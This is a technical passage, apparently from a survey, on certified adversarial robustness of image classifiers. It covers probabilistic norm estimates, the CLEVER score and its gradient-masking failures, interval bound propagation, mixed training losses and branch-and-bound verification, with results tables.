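Wong and colleagues correctly state that 200 columns and a slack of 0.22 achieve this. In the formula, a is 0.158 and c is 0.01246, so the tail is at most e^(−2.49), or about 0.083. Raising 0.083 to the tenth power and multiplying by 6,572 gives a failure probability of at most one in ten million, well below the target of one in a hundred. A slack of 0.17 would also have met the target.

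The method is more conservative than its 28% inflation factor implies, because the largest of ten estimates is usually too high before any inflation. When each estimate uses 200 columns, the largest is typically about 19% above the true norm, so inflating it by 28% gives a final bound that is about 52% too high.

Pooling the columns of all ten matrices is simpler than taking the maximum of ten estimates, and it gives a tighter bound with the same guarantee and the same random numbers. The geometric mean over all 2,000 columns has a tail of at most e^(−2,000c), the same limit as for the maximum. It is also the geometric mean of the ten separate estimates, so it can never exceed the largest of them. The table applies each option to the norm of 7 from the linear example, with the chance of error spread over 6,572 estimates.

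| Estimate | Columns | Slack | Failure probability at most | Typical upper bound on a norm of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One geometric mean | 200 | 0.45 | About 1 in 200 | 12.7 |
| Largest of ten, published settings | 2,000 | 0.22 | 1 in 10 million | 10.6 |
| Largest of ten | 2,000 | 0.17 | About 1 in 200 | 10.0 |
| One geometric mean of all columns | 2,000 | 0.17 | About 1 in 200 | 8.4 |

In that example the margin was 2 and the robust radius 0.286. An upper bound of 10.6 on the norm certifies a radius of about 0.19, and an upper bound of 8.4 certifies about 0.24. A deep network loses more of the certified radius, because inflated norms in early layers also loosen the relaxation of later ones. Wong and colleagues report no test errors computed with this method, so it isn't clear how much certified accuracy it would lose in practice.

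There is little reason to use the probabilistic certifier on this network. It has to estimate the norm of ν₁ and one type of sum for each of the three hidden layers. At 2,000 columns each, these four estimates take 8,000 passes. The exact method needs at most 5,588, one for each of the 784 pixels and 4,804 hidden units, and its certificate is tighter and deterministic.

The comparison changes for larger networks, because the number of columns grows only with the logarithm of N. The large CIFAR-10 network has 62,464 hidden units in six layers, which gives N = 120,320 when counted the same way. That is 18 times as many estimates, but the same slack and failure probability require only about 22% more columns. An exact computation could need up to 32,768 passes for the first hidden layer alone, so an estimate with a slack of 0.17 and roughly 2,300 columns could save a lot of computation. A slack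 of 0.05 would not, because it takes about 25,000 columns even on the MNIST network.

### What would void the guarantee

As with randomized smoothing, the failure probability holds even for an image that an attacker chose, as long as the network and the image were fixed before the random draws.

Suppose a user reruns the procedure on an image until it passes. If the image is vulnerable and each run has a 1% chance of certifying it by mistake, the chance of at least one false certificate reaches 50% after 69 runs. Keeping the most favourable run roughly adds the small error probabilities together, whereas the published method multiplies them because it reports success only if the largest norm estimates allow it. A user who wants several attempts can fix their number in advance and divide δ among them.

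The guarantee also fails if the certifier corrects the norms at the output but uses plain medians for the layers in between. Consider again a network with one input and one hidden unit that receives it unchanged. Let x = −1.8 and ε = 2, so the unit's true limits are −3.8 and 0.2, and let the margin be 0.1 minus the unit's output. An attacker who moves the input to 0.2 lowers the margin to −0.1, which changes the prediction.

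The norm here is 1, the size of the unit's only weight. Suppose the program estimates it anyway and gets 0.85. The computed limits are then −3.5 and −0.1. Both are negative, so the program treats the unit as always off, the backward pass multiplies by zero, and the computed J is 0.1. The program then issues a false certificate. Inflating the final norm by 28% doesn't help, because that norm is now zero. Any estimate below 0.9 has this effect, and the median of 50 columns falls below 0.9 in about one draw in three.

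The tail bound of Li and colleagues also requires a vector that is fixed before the random draws. The training algorithm of Wong and colleagues draws a Cauchy matrix at the input and carries it forward from layer to layer. The estimates for early layers determine the slopes u/(u − ℓ) there, and these slopes affect the vectors whose norms the program estimates later, so those vectors depend on the same random numbers used to measure them. The appendix on high-probability certificates doesn't discuss this dependence. A certifier can remove it by drawing new columns for each layer after fixing the limits of the layers below. This takes extra passes, but their number grows with the depth of the network rather than with its number of units.

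### The dispute over the word "provable"

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wong and colleagues objected that an estimated lower bound is not a lower bound. The reviewer called the work an important contribution and thought it was the first verification method to handle more than 10,000 hidden units in reasonable time. But the reviewer feared that readers would mistake the method for a deterministic defence, and wasn't convinced that the construction in the appendix justified calling it provable. The reviewer proposed changing the title to "Scaling adversarial defenses with statistical guarantees", and wanted a comparison with an existing method that estimates the robust radius using extreme value theory, since both methods produced estimates.

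After reading the reply, the reviewer agreed that the geometric-mean estimator is not necessary at test time, which suggests that the reply had pointed to the exact computation. The reviewer still recommended emphasising that the guarantee is probabilistic, and remarked that the method had certified the training data rather than the test data. The published paper kept "provable" in its title, though its appendix calls the median "a good heuristic for training" but "still only an estimate of the bound".

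The reviewer was right about the median. Even "statistical guarantees" would have been too generous, because an uncorrected median comes with no stated probability that the whole bound is valid. The phrase fits the geometric-mean construction but is too weak for an exact check. The remark about training data is less persuasive, because the medians computed in training don't certify the training images either, and a certificate for a test image depends only on what the certifier computes for that image. So whether "provable" was the right word for the published results depends on how the test errors were obtained.

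### Which bound produced the published test errors

Wong and colleagues don't say outright whether they computed their test errors with exact norms or random projections. They write that all results use 50 random projections unless otherwise noted, and they label only one MNIST network in the main table as "exact". Taken literally, this covers the test errors too. But they also describe each robust test error as an upper bound on the error under any attack within the ball, and they stress that they report verified performance. That description is correct for exact norms, or with high probability for properly inflated estimates, but not for medians. They also state that the bound can be computed exactly at test time. The 50 projections therefore probably refer to training, though the wording allows the other reading.

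If the norms were exact, the published errors are deterministic upper bounds for those test images. If the norms were medians, the published errors are estimates that may be above or below the true bound, and which is more likely depends on the data. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, where about 95% of the images pass, the published error would probably be too high, as with the noisy training errors. Part of the half-point gap between exact training and training with projections could then come from the measurement. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where nearly 80% of the images fail, noise could instead move more images above zero than below it, making the published error too low.

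An exact check of the trained networks would remove the doubt, regardless of how the original figures were computed. Locus Lab has released the code and models for both papers, so other researchers can run that check.

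## CLEVER, an estimated lower bound used as a robustness score

The reviewer wanted to see random projections compared with CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. CLEVER starts from a valid lower bound on the robust radius, but the bound contains a quantity that is too hard to compute, so the program estimates it from random samples. This estimate is the final result and is not checked afterwards, whereas Wong and colleagues used their estimates to train a network that an exact method could then check.

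### A valid bound from the largest gradient

The bound is a local version of the Lipschitz certificate described earlier. Let g be the margin over one competing class, viewed as a function of the input, and let L be its largest gradient norm anywhere in a ball of radius R around the original input x₀. The competing class cannot overtake the predicted one for any change shorter than

min(g(x₀)/L, R).

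The bound is capped at R because L covers only gradients inside the ball. The gradient is measured in the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 distances and in the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ distances. In the linear example, the formula gives the exact robust radius, 2/7. The smallest value over all competing classes is a lower bound on the distance to any change of prediction. Weng and colleagues prove that the bound also holds for ReLU networks, even though their gradient doesn't exist at the kinks.

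One backward pass gives the gradient at a single point, but finding the largest gradient in the ball is much harder. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove that under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The approximation factor they rule out grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

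### Estimating the largest gradient from samples

CLEVER draws 1,024 points uniformly from the ball, computes the gradient norm at each, and keeps the largest. It does this 500 times, fits a probability distribution to the 500 maxima, and takes the upper end of the fitted distribution as L. The experiments used R = 5.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory, which does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into any limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. Its cumulative distribution function is

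exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 above it.

The program chooses a, b and c to make the observed maxima as likely as possible, and a is the estimate of L. This estimate is usually somewhat above the largest norm in the sample, because the fit extrapolates from how the maxima become sparser at higher values.

This takes 512,000 gradients for each image and competing class. Based on Weng and colleagues' timings on one graphics card, that is about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 for Inception-v3, two classifiers of ordinary photographs. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

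They also tested whether the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution. At the usual 5% level, the test didn't reject this for at least 93.3% of the images in every setting. The test is lenient, since the program had fitted the distribution to the same maxima. An appendix to the paper also shows that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer the gradient norm takes only finitely many values. The largest value then has a positive probability, so with enough draws the maximum equals it, and no limiting curve exists. A smooth curve can still describe the samples well when the network has very many linear pieces, but the theorem doesn't justify using the curve's endpoint as an estimate of L.

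### Scores compared with attacks and exact values

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances at which two attacks succeeded. The table gives average ℓ2 distances for Carlini and Wagner's attack, the stronger of the two in ℓ2, when the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Network | Data | Distance found by the attack | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | ImageNet photographs | 0.837 | 0.617 |
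| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 0.767 | 0.357 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet photographs | 0.628 | 0.524 |
| Convolutional | MNIST digits | 2.377 | 1.257 |
| Convolutional, bounded ReLU | MNIST digits | 2.349 | 3.312 |

An attack gives only an upper bound on the robust radius, so a score above the attack distance is certainly too high, and a score below it may be too. The score exceeded the attack distance for 4% of the images on MobileNet and ResNet-50 and for 25% on Inception-v3, where Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small.

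On the last network in the table, the average score was 41% above the attack distance. As a defence, this network's units cap their output at a fixed value. A capped unit passes no gradient back, which may be why the samples missed the steep parts. The problem was hard to detect from the fit, since the test accepted the reverse Weibull distribution for 93.3% of these images. The average score was also too high on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with one hidden layer. With the runner-up class as the target, it was 0.599, while the attack needed only 0.262.

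Jordan and Dimakis measured the error in L itself by computing its exact value for small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, over ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low on average, which makes the computed radius about 59% larger than the theorem allows. Taking the largest gradient norm from a random sample, without any fit, gave a value 42% too low, so the extrapolation removed little of the error. On networks trained on synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, which is safer because it makes the computed radius smaller.

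In the digit experiment, a linear relaxation of the exact method gave a valid upper bound on L, though it was 39% too high. It took 0.2 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for CLEVER.

At other times CLEVER is very accurate. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares it with a validated method, which also encloses all rounding errors. For a small digit classifier and a ball of radius 0.001, the two agreed to within 0.0001%. On networks with a single input, CLEVER was about 1% too low on average. But at one point in training it returned a value near 127, when its values at all other points were below 4, and only the comparison with the validated method revealed this outlier.

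An estimate of L that is too low doesn't always push the score above the robust radius, because the theorem's bound is usually loose. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), by several of CLEVER's creators, compares the score with exact distances and certified bounds, and lists CLEVER as "uncertified". On a digit classifier with 20 units per layer, the average exact distance was 0.078, the CLEVER score 0.043 and the paper's best fast certificate 0.031. An exact calculation was infeasible on a network with three layers of 1,024 units, where the best certificate was 0.024, the score 0.072 and the attack distance 0.148. The score is most appealing on networks of this size and above, where valid bounds become very loose, but nobody can measure its error on those networks.

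### Goodfellow's counterexamples

Goodfellow (2018) replied in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER doesn't supply the lower bound a security guarantee needs, because "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He then showed that gradient masking can make the score fail, just as it can make attacks fail. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, even though the examples still exist.

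His construction takes an ordinary, vulnerable network and rounds every input value to one of 255 levels per unit before passing it to the network. This hardly changes the predictions or the adversarial examples. The rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and a random point has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump. All 512,000 gradients are therefore zero, so the network appears constant and the score rises to its cap.

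CLEVER's theorem excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp that fills a small fraction δ of the step. This makes the function Lipschitz continuous, so the theorem applies, but the chance of sampling a ramp approaches zero as δ shrinks. His illustration uses a δ of one fifth, which is too large for sampling to miss the ramps in a real image, because about 157 of a digit's 784 pixels would land on ramps in every draw. For 512,000 draws of 784 pixels to be likely to miss every ramp, δ must be around 10⁻¹⁰, which leaves a 4% chance that at least one pixel lands on a ramp.

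A ramp that narrow falls between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, so on a computer it turns back into a jump. Goodfellow's second argument is that this kind of rounding can make gradients vanish even with no defence in place. For instance, a sigmoid unit's output levels off at both ends, and far enough along the flat part the computer rounds the slope to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

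Gradient masking is still a practical problem. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) excluded some models from its comparison because altered or masked gradients prevented AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, from running on them. The paper suggests that earlier work may have overestimated these models' robustness.

### Steep regions that no sample reaches

The staircase is an extreme case of a general problem. If the steep part of the network fills a fraction p of the ball, n independent samples all miss it with probability

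(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each sample has probability p of landing in a region, CLEVER's 512,000 samples all miss it 0.6% of the time when p = 10⁻⁵, 60% when p = 10⁻⁶, and about 95% when p = 10⁻⁷.

A function of one input shows the consequence. The input is x = 0 and the ball is the interval from −1 to 1. The margin is 1 up to x = 0.1, falls to −1 over a ramp two millionths wide, where the slope is −1 million, and stays at −1 after that. Two ReLU units are enough to build this function. The ramp fills one millionth of the interval, so there is a 60% chance that every sampled gradient is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible, even though the robust radius is about 0.1.

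With many inputs, a region can be wide in every direction and still have almost no volume. In an ℓ∞ ball around a 784-pixel image, a steep region that spans 98% of the ball's width in every pixel fills only 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and there is a 93% chance that all 512,000 samples miss it. In an ℓ2 ball, nearly all of the volume lies close to the surface. In 784 dimensions, only about one in 10³⁶ uniform draws from a ball of radius 5 lands within 4.5 of the centre. The attack on the MNIST networks succeeded at a distance of about 2, so the sampled gradients come from much further out than the adversarial examples.

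Fitting a distribution doesn't help with a region that the samples missed. Suppose two networks are identical except inside that region, where one has gradient norms of at most 7 and the other reaches 70. If no sample lands there, both networks produce the same 500 maxima, and therefore the same fitted curve, test result and score. With a margin of 2, the theorem gives a radius of 0.286 for the first network and 0.029 for the second. The extrapolation assumes that gradient norms beyond the sample follow the same pattern as those within it, and the sample can't test that assumption.

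*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) puts the general point plainly: unless every point has been sampled, data can give a lower confidence bound on a Lipschitz constant but not an upper one. An upper bound needs outside knowledge, such as a limit on how fast the sampled quantity can vary. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) restates a lemma of this type. If a function on a d-dimensional region has Lipschitz constant k, then with probability 1 − δ the best of n uniform samples falls short of the true maximum by at most

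k × (diameter of the region) × (ln(1/δ)/n)^(1/d).

For 784 dimensions, 512,000 samples and δ = 0.01, the last factor is 0.985, so sampling improves the trivial limit by 1.5%. Even this improvement is unavailable for a ReLU network, because the gradient norm jumps between linear pieces and so has no finite k.

The geometric-mean estimator of the previous section avoids this difficulty because its user chooses the distribution of the random numbers and so knows the chance of a large underestimate in advance. By contrast, the distribution of gradient norms over a ball depends on the network, which the user is still trying to understand.

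### The 2018 extensions

Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered Goodfellow in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. One extension is a second theorem, for networks that are smooth enough to have second derivatives. Let γ be the margin at the original input, b the gradient norm there, and a the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives anywhere in the ball. The margin then stays positive for any change shorter than

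(−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a,

again capped at R. The program can compute b directly, but it has to estimate a, and it does so with the same sampling and the same kind of fit. On a CIFAR-10 network the two scores were similar on average, for example 0.024 and 0.026 when the target was the runner-up class. The second-order theorem is valid and sometimes gives a larger radius. It does nothing about regions that sampling misses. With the corners of the narrow ramp rounded off, the gradient at the original input is still zero, nearly every sampled second derivative is too, and the score still reaches its cap.

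The other extension deals with masking directly. When a known layer such as a staircase blocks the gradient, the program applies the layer on the forward pass and treats it as the identity on the backward pass. Attackers had already used this technique against such defences. Weng and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet classifier with two masking layers. The average score for a random target class was 0.356 without either layer, 0.262 with reduced colour depth and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so the masking no longer inflated the score.

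Weng and colleagues concluded that Goodfellow's concerns "can be safely eliminated". That is true of the staircase layer when the evaluator knows it is there, and Goodfellow had already suggested that removing it might give reasonable estimates. They also point out that CLEVER is meant for designers who can inspect the whole network, and that it computes gradients analytically instead of comparing rounded outputs at nearby points. Computing gradients this way is a fair answer to the claim that every function on a computer is discontinuous.

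The rest of the objection still holds. Weng and colleagues say that saturated sigmoids cause no trouble because CLEVER uses the scores before the final layer converts them to probabilities, but this doesn't address sigmoids inside the network. They expect random sampling to escape small areas of masked gradients, but that doesn't help when a flat region fills most of the ball. Replacing a layer with the identity gives gradients of a different function, so the theorem no longer covers the network under test. The estimate is better but still has no stated probability of being a valid bound.

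### What researchers use the scores for now

Recent work mostly uses CLEVER and related measures to compare networks or inputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, ranked four CIFAR-10 classifiers by CLEVER and several other measures. The CLEVER ranking matched the ranking by the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack for five of the six pairs, all except ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Four models is a small sample, but we would expect this result if CLEVER's errors are similar across ordinarily trained networks.

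The errors differ when one of the networks masks its gradients. In the table above, the attack succeeded at almost the same distance on the two MNIST networks, but the one with bounded units had a CLEVER score 2.6 times as high. Weng and colleagues took such increases as a sign that the defence worked. A ranking that includes a new defence is therefore unreliable unless someone checks for masking separately. Training a network to raise its CLEVER score would be riskier still, because the optimiser can raise the score by hiding steep regions instead of removing them.

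A score can also help decide where to use computation. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (Xu, Wang and Lu, 2026) uses a variant of CLEVER to predict which images will need more computation in adversarial tests of an object detector, and states that this score is not a certified radius. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens models with a different score, which is quick to compute, before running AutoAttack. Over ten models, the screening and AutoAttack rankings had a correlation of 0.82, which means that about 91% of the pairs were in the same order, and the screening was 30 times faster. A separate check detected masked gradients in 11 of 12 known cases. The same approach would work with verification, by attacking the low-scoring inputs first and sending the high-scoring ones to a sound verifier. A wrong score would then waste some time, but it couldn't produce a false certificate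 unless someone skipped the verifier because the score was high.

Papers use the name "CLEVER" for different quantities. Zhang and colleagues report a gradient norm, so a smaller value means a more robust network, the reverse of the original score. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports an average distance for each class of network traffic. Papers also sometimes don't clearly distinguish estimates from bounds. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) introduces CLEVER directly after a sentence about computing "tighter upper bounds", although it then describes the method as an estimate. Some methods, such as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), do compute valid local upper bounds.

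The distinction matters most when a safety argument relies on the estimate. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) concerns systems that learn by trial and error without entering dangerous states. Its method needs a Lipschitz constant for the environment, which it suggests estimating with an older extreme value method by Wood and Zhang that uses the slopes between pairs of recorded points. If the estimate is too low, the method could rule out outcomes that can occur. Weng and colleagues had tried the same slope method on image classifiers, and for the convolutional MNIST network it gave an average radius of 9.9, although the attack had succeeded at 2.4. A control problem with a few variables may be much easier to sample, but the estimate is still not a guaranteed upper limit on the constant.

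## Training on bounds known to be invalid, then verifying the result

The strongest current methods for training certifiable networks also use estimates that can understate the true worst case, as their designers acknowledge. Unlike CLEVER's score, these estimates only guide training, and a sound verifier then checks the finished network. Their errors are systematic, so they don't largely cancel out as the noise from random projections does.

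The methods combine an attack, which underestimates the worst-case loss, with interval bound propagation, which overestimates it.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the perturbation ball is already a box, with the original input at its centre and radius ε in every direction. If the inputs to a linear layer lie in a box with centre c and radius δ, its outputs lie in a box with

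centre Wc + b and radius |W|δ,

where W holds the layer's weights, b holds its bias terms, and |W| is W with all minus signs removed. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the lower and upper limits gives the limits of its output. After the last layer, the program subtracts the highest possible score of a competing class from the lowest possible score of the predicted class, which gives a valid lower bound on the margin.

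Interval propagation gives valid but loose bounds because it treats units as if they varied independently. For example, relu(x) − relu(x) is always 0. For x between −1 and 1, interval propagation gives each term a range from 0 to 1, so it bounds the difference by [−1, 1], as if one term could be 0 while the other is 1. The triangle relaxation bounds each term as a function of x, which narrows the range to [−0.5, 0.5].

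The looseness grows from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear layers multiply the box's radius by between 10 and 100. ReLU layers shrink it, but not enough to compensate, so in a network trained by other means the box grows exponentially with depth.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network trained on the interval bound adapts until the bound is tight. One sign of this is that it has fewer unstable ReLU units, those whose lower and upper limits lie on opposite sides of zero. On CIFAR-10, with an allowed change of 2/255, Müller's group found that 1.2% of units were unstable in a network trained on intervals, compared with 65.5% in one trained against attacks.

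The adaptation restricts the weights so much that the network classifies ordinary images less accurately. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods under the same conditions. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, interval training reached 67.49% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 91.27% for a network with the same architecture and no robust training.

### Training against attacks

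Adversarial training errs in the other direction, using a lower bound on the worst-case loss. For each training image, it runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the ball, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The loss at the final point is the lower bound used for training.

In the same comparison, a network trained this way classified 88.67% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41%. Mao and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds. Ten images is a small sample, since a network certifiable on a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. But one would expect a low figure when most of the units are unstable.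 The network may well be robust on most of that 72%, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

The obvious remedy for loose interval bounds is to train on a tighter valid bound. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations on MNIST digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. To measure tightness, they counted how many images each relaxation could certify on an ordinarily trained network across a range of radii. They then trained a new network with each relaxation and certified it with that same relaxation.

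| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation produced the best network. hBox uses intervals for unstable units and exact linear relations for everything else. CROWN relaxes each unit as Wong and Kolter do, except that it chooses the lower edge according to which of the unit's limits is further from zero. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.

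The cause must lie in the optimisation. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best possible network under the tighter one has certified accuracy at least as high as the best under the looser one. hBox is strictly tighter than interval propagation, so a perfect optimiser could not have done worse with it. They offer two explanations for why gradient descent does worse with hBox.

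One is that some relaxations make the training loss jump. Suppose the expression above becomes relu(x + w) − relu(x + w), which is still always 0, and training adjusts w. While the units are unstable, hBox gives a lower bound of −1 − w, which falls towards −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both units are active throughout the ball, so the terms cancel and the bound jumps to 0. Just below that point, following the gradient reduces w, moving it away from the jump. Interval propagation gives the same bound up to w = 1 and stays at −2 afterwards, which is looser but avoids the jump. CROWN's bound also jumps whenever it switches between lower edges.

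They call the other explanation sensitivity. When the first layer's weights shift by an amount δ, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. Wong and Kolter's relaxation is also continuous, but it multiplies by the slope u/(u − ℓ) at every unstable unit, and both u and ℓ depend on the weights. The bound is therefore a ratio of polynomials in δ. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, their formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

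We can't separate these causes using the table, because it has only five relaxations and they differ in several ways. A further experiment by Jovanović's group comes closer. They loosened interval propagation by widening every unit's interval by a fixed amount on each side, then built variants that widened it by less but in jumps. Both variants described here are strictly tighter than the continuous version. At one setting, the continuous version reached 80.0% certified accuracy, a variant with few jumps reached 81.8%, and a variant with very many jumps reached 57.0%. So tightness helps when the loss is otherwise well behaved, but enough jumps outweigh that benefit. The group also tried to repair the tighter relaxations directly, but each repair tended to worsen another property, and none of the results beat plain intervals.

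*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses the same problem by smoothing the loss, but Mao's group still describes intervals as the most effective approximation for training.

### Small boxes

If tighter valid bounds are hard to train on, one can instead keep the intervals and give up validity. Müller's group did this with a method called SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions. For each training image, the program

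- runs an attack to find a point in the ball with a high loss;
- chooses a small radius λε, where λ is between 0 and 1;
- moves the point inwards, if necessary, until a box of that radius around it fits inside the ball; and
- propagates intervals for this small box only.

Let mᵢ be the resulting lower bound on the margin over competing class i. The training loss is

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)),

with the sum running over the competing classes. This is the usual cross-entropy loss, with margin bounds in place of actual margins. At λ = 1 it is the interval loss, and as λ goes to 0 it becomes the attack loss.

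The loss covers only the small box. Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, the box takes up about one part in 10³⁹⁹⁷ of the ball's volume at λ = 0.05, one of the values used on that dataset. If the attack puts the box in the wrong place, the loss can be far too low.

A network with one input shows how. Let the original input be 0 and ε = 1, and let the margin be

1.5 − relu(x) − 2 relu(−x).

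The margin is 0.5 at x = 1 and −0.5 at x = −1, so the input is not robust. An attack that starts to the right of 0 follows the slope to x = 1. With λ = 0.1, the small box runs from 0.8 to 1, and the interval bound on the margin over it is also 0.5. The loss computed from this bound is ln(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.474, but the true worst-case loss is 0.974. The interval bound over the whole ball is 1.5 − 1 − 2 = −1.5, which gives a loss of 1.701, because it is computed as if both ReLU units could reach their maximum at once.

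In exchange, shrinking the box reduces the looseness of the bounds more than proportionally. Trained networks have more inactive than active units, and a large box switches on many inactive units that a small box would leave at zero. Müller and colleagues prove that, under this kind of asymmetry, the average output radius of a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the input radius. The SABR loss also conflicts less with ordinary accuracy. Its gradient had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the gradient of the ordinary loss, compared with 0.56 for the interval loss (1 means the same direction).

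### Mixing the two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that even simpler combinations work as well. They call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter α moves it continuously, and without ever decreasing, from the attack loss at α = 0 to the interval loss at α = 1. SABR qualifies, with λ as the parameter. Their most direct alternative, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

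L = (1 − α) × L_attack + α × L_interval.

Two others, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP, average the margins or the logarithms of the losses instead.

A weighted average of a number that is too low and one that is too high can fall on either side of the true value. In the one-input example, α = 0.01 gives 0.486, about half the true worst-case loss of 0.974, and α = 0.5 gives 1.088, which is above it. The average equals the true loss at about α = 0.41, but this value differs between images and changes with the network's weights, so no fixed α below 1 guarantees a valid bound.

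De Palma and colleagues found that the values of α giving the best balance of ordinary and robust performance did not bring the training loss closest to the true worst case. They tested this on 100 validation images, using a long verifier run in place of the exact worst case. At a radius of 2/255 the better training losses were too high on average, and at 8/255 they were too low. A hundred images from one data set is limited evidence, but it fits the paradox described above, where the accuracy of a bound was also a poor guide to how well it trained.

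It also suggests why these losses avoid the problem that Raghunathan and colleagues raised with training on attacks, that the optimiser drifts towards networks that only look robust. At 2/255, the best values of α for MTL-IBP were between 0.001 and 0.01, but interval losses on such networks are so large that even this small weight matters. The optimiser can't reduce the interval term just by making adversarial examples harder for the attack to find.

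### Checking the finished network by branch and bound

None of these training losses proves that a network is robust. Verification with plain interval bounds also fails for networks trained with small λ or α, because they have not adapted to intervals over the whole ball. The usual verification method is branch and bound.

1. Compute a valid lower bound on the margin over the ball, usually with a linear relaxation. If it is positive, the input has a certificate.
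2. Run an attack. If it finds a point with a negative margin, that point is a counterexample.
3. If neither step settles the question, pick an unstable ReLU unit and split the problem in two. In one part the unit's input is at least zero, so the unit passes it through unchanged, and in the other it is at most zero, so the unit outputs zero.
4. Repeat the process on each part. The input has a certificate once every part has a positive lower bound.

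Suppose the margin is 0.3 + relu(x) − relu(x), again for x between −1 and 1. The true value is always 0.3, but the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.2, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. Splitting on the first unit gives one part with x ≥ 0, where both units output x, and another with x ≤ 0, where both output zero. The two terms cancel in each part, so the bound is 0.3 in both and the proof is complete. Plain interval arithmetic would still give −0.7 in the part with x ≥ 0 because it treats the two terms as independent, so splitting needs a relaxation that keeps track of their shared dependence on x.

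Branch and bound is complete if given unlimited time. But each split can double the number of parts, and 100 unstable units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Researchers therefore set a time limit, often 1,000 seconds per image, and count an image as not certified if the time runs out. Timeouts can make the published certified accuracy too low, but they can't produce a false certificate if the verifier has no bugs or rounding errors.

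The choice of verifier makes a large difference at small radii. One MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 51.35% at 2/255 when checked with CROWN alone and 63.24% with branch and bound. At 8/255 the gain was less than a percentage point, from 34.64% to 35.44%.

### Certified accuracy since 2018

The table gives the highest certified accuracy for each setting, followed by the same network's ordinary accuracy. The 2018 figures are for Wong and colleagues' best single networks, assuming the team computed its test errors exactly. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

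| Data and allowed change (ℓ∞) | Wong and colleagues, 2018 | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | Ordinary accuracy without robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.33% / 98.92% | 98.52% / 99.16% | – | 99.50% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | – | 93.95% / 98.56% | 94.00% / 98.52% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.89% / 68.28% | 64.41% / 78.82% | 64.54% / 79.87% | 91.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.78% / 28.67% | 35.41% / 54.28% | 35.35% / 50.98% | 91.27% |
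| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | – | 27.73% / 35.97% | 30.67% / 39.75% | 47.96% |

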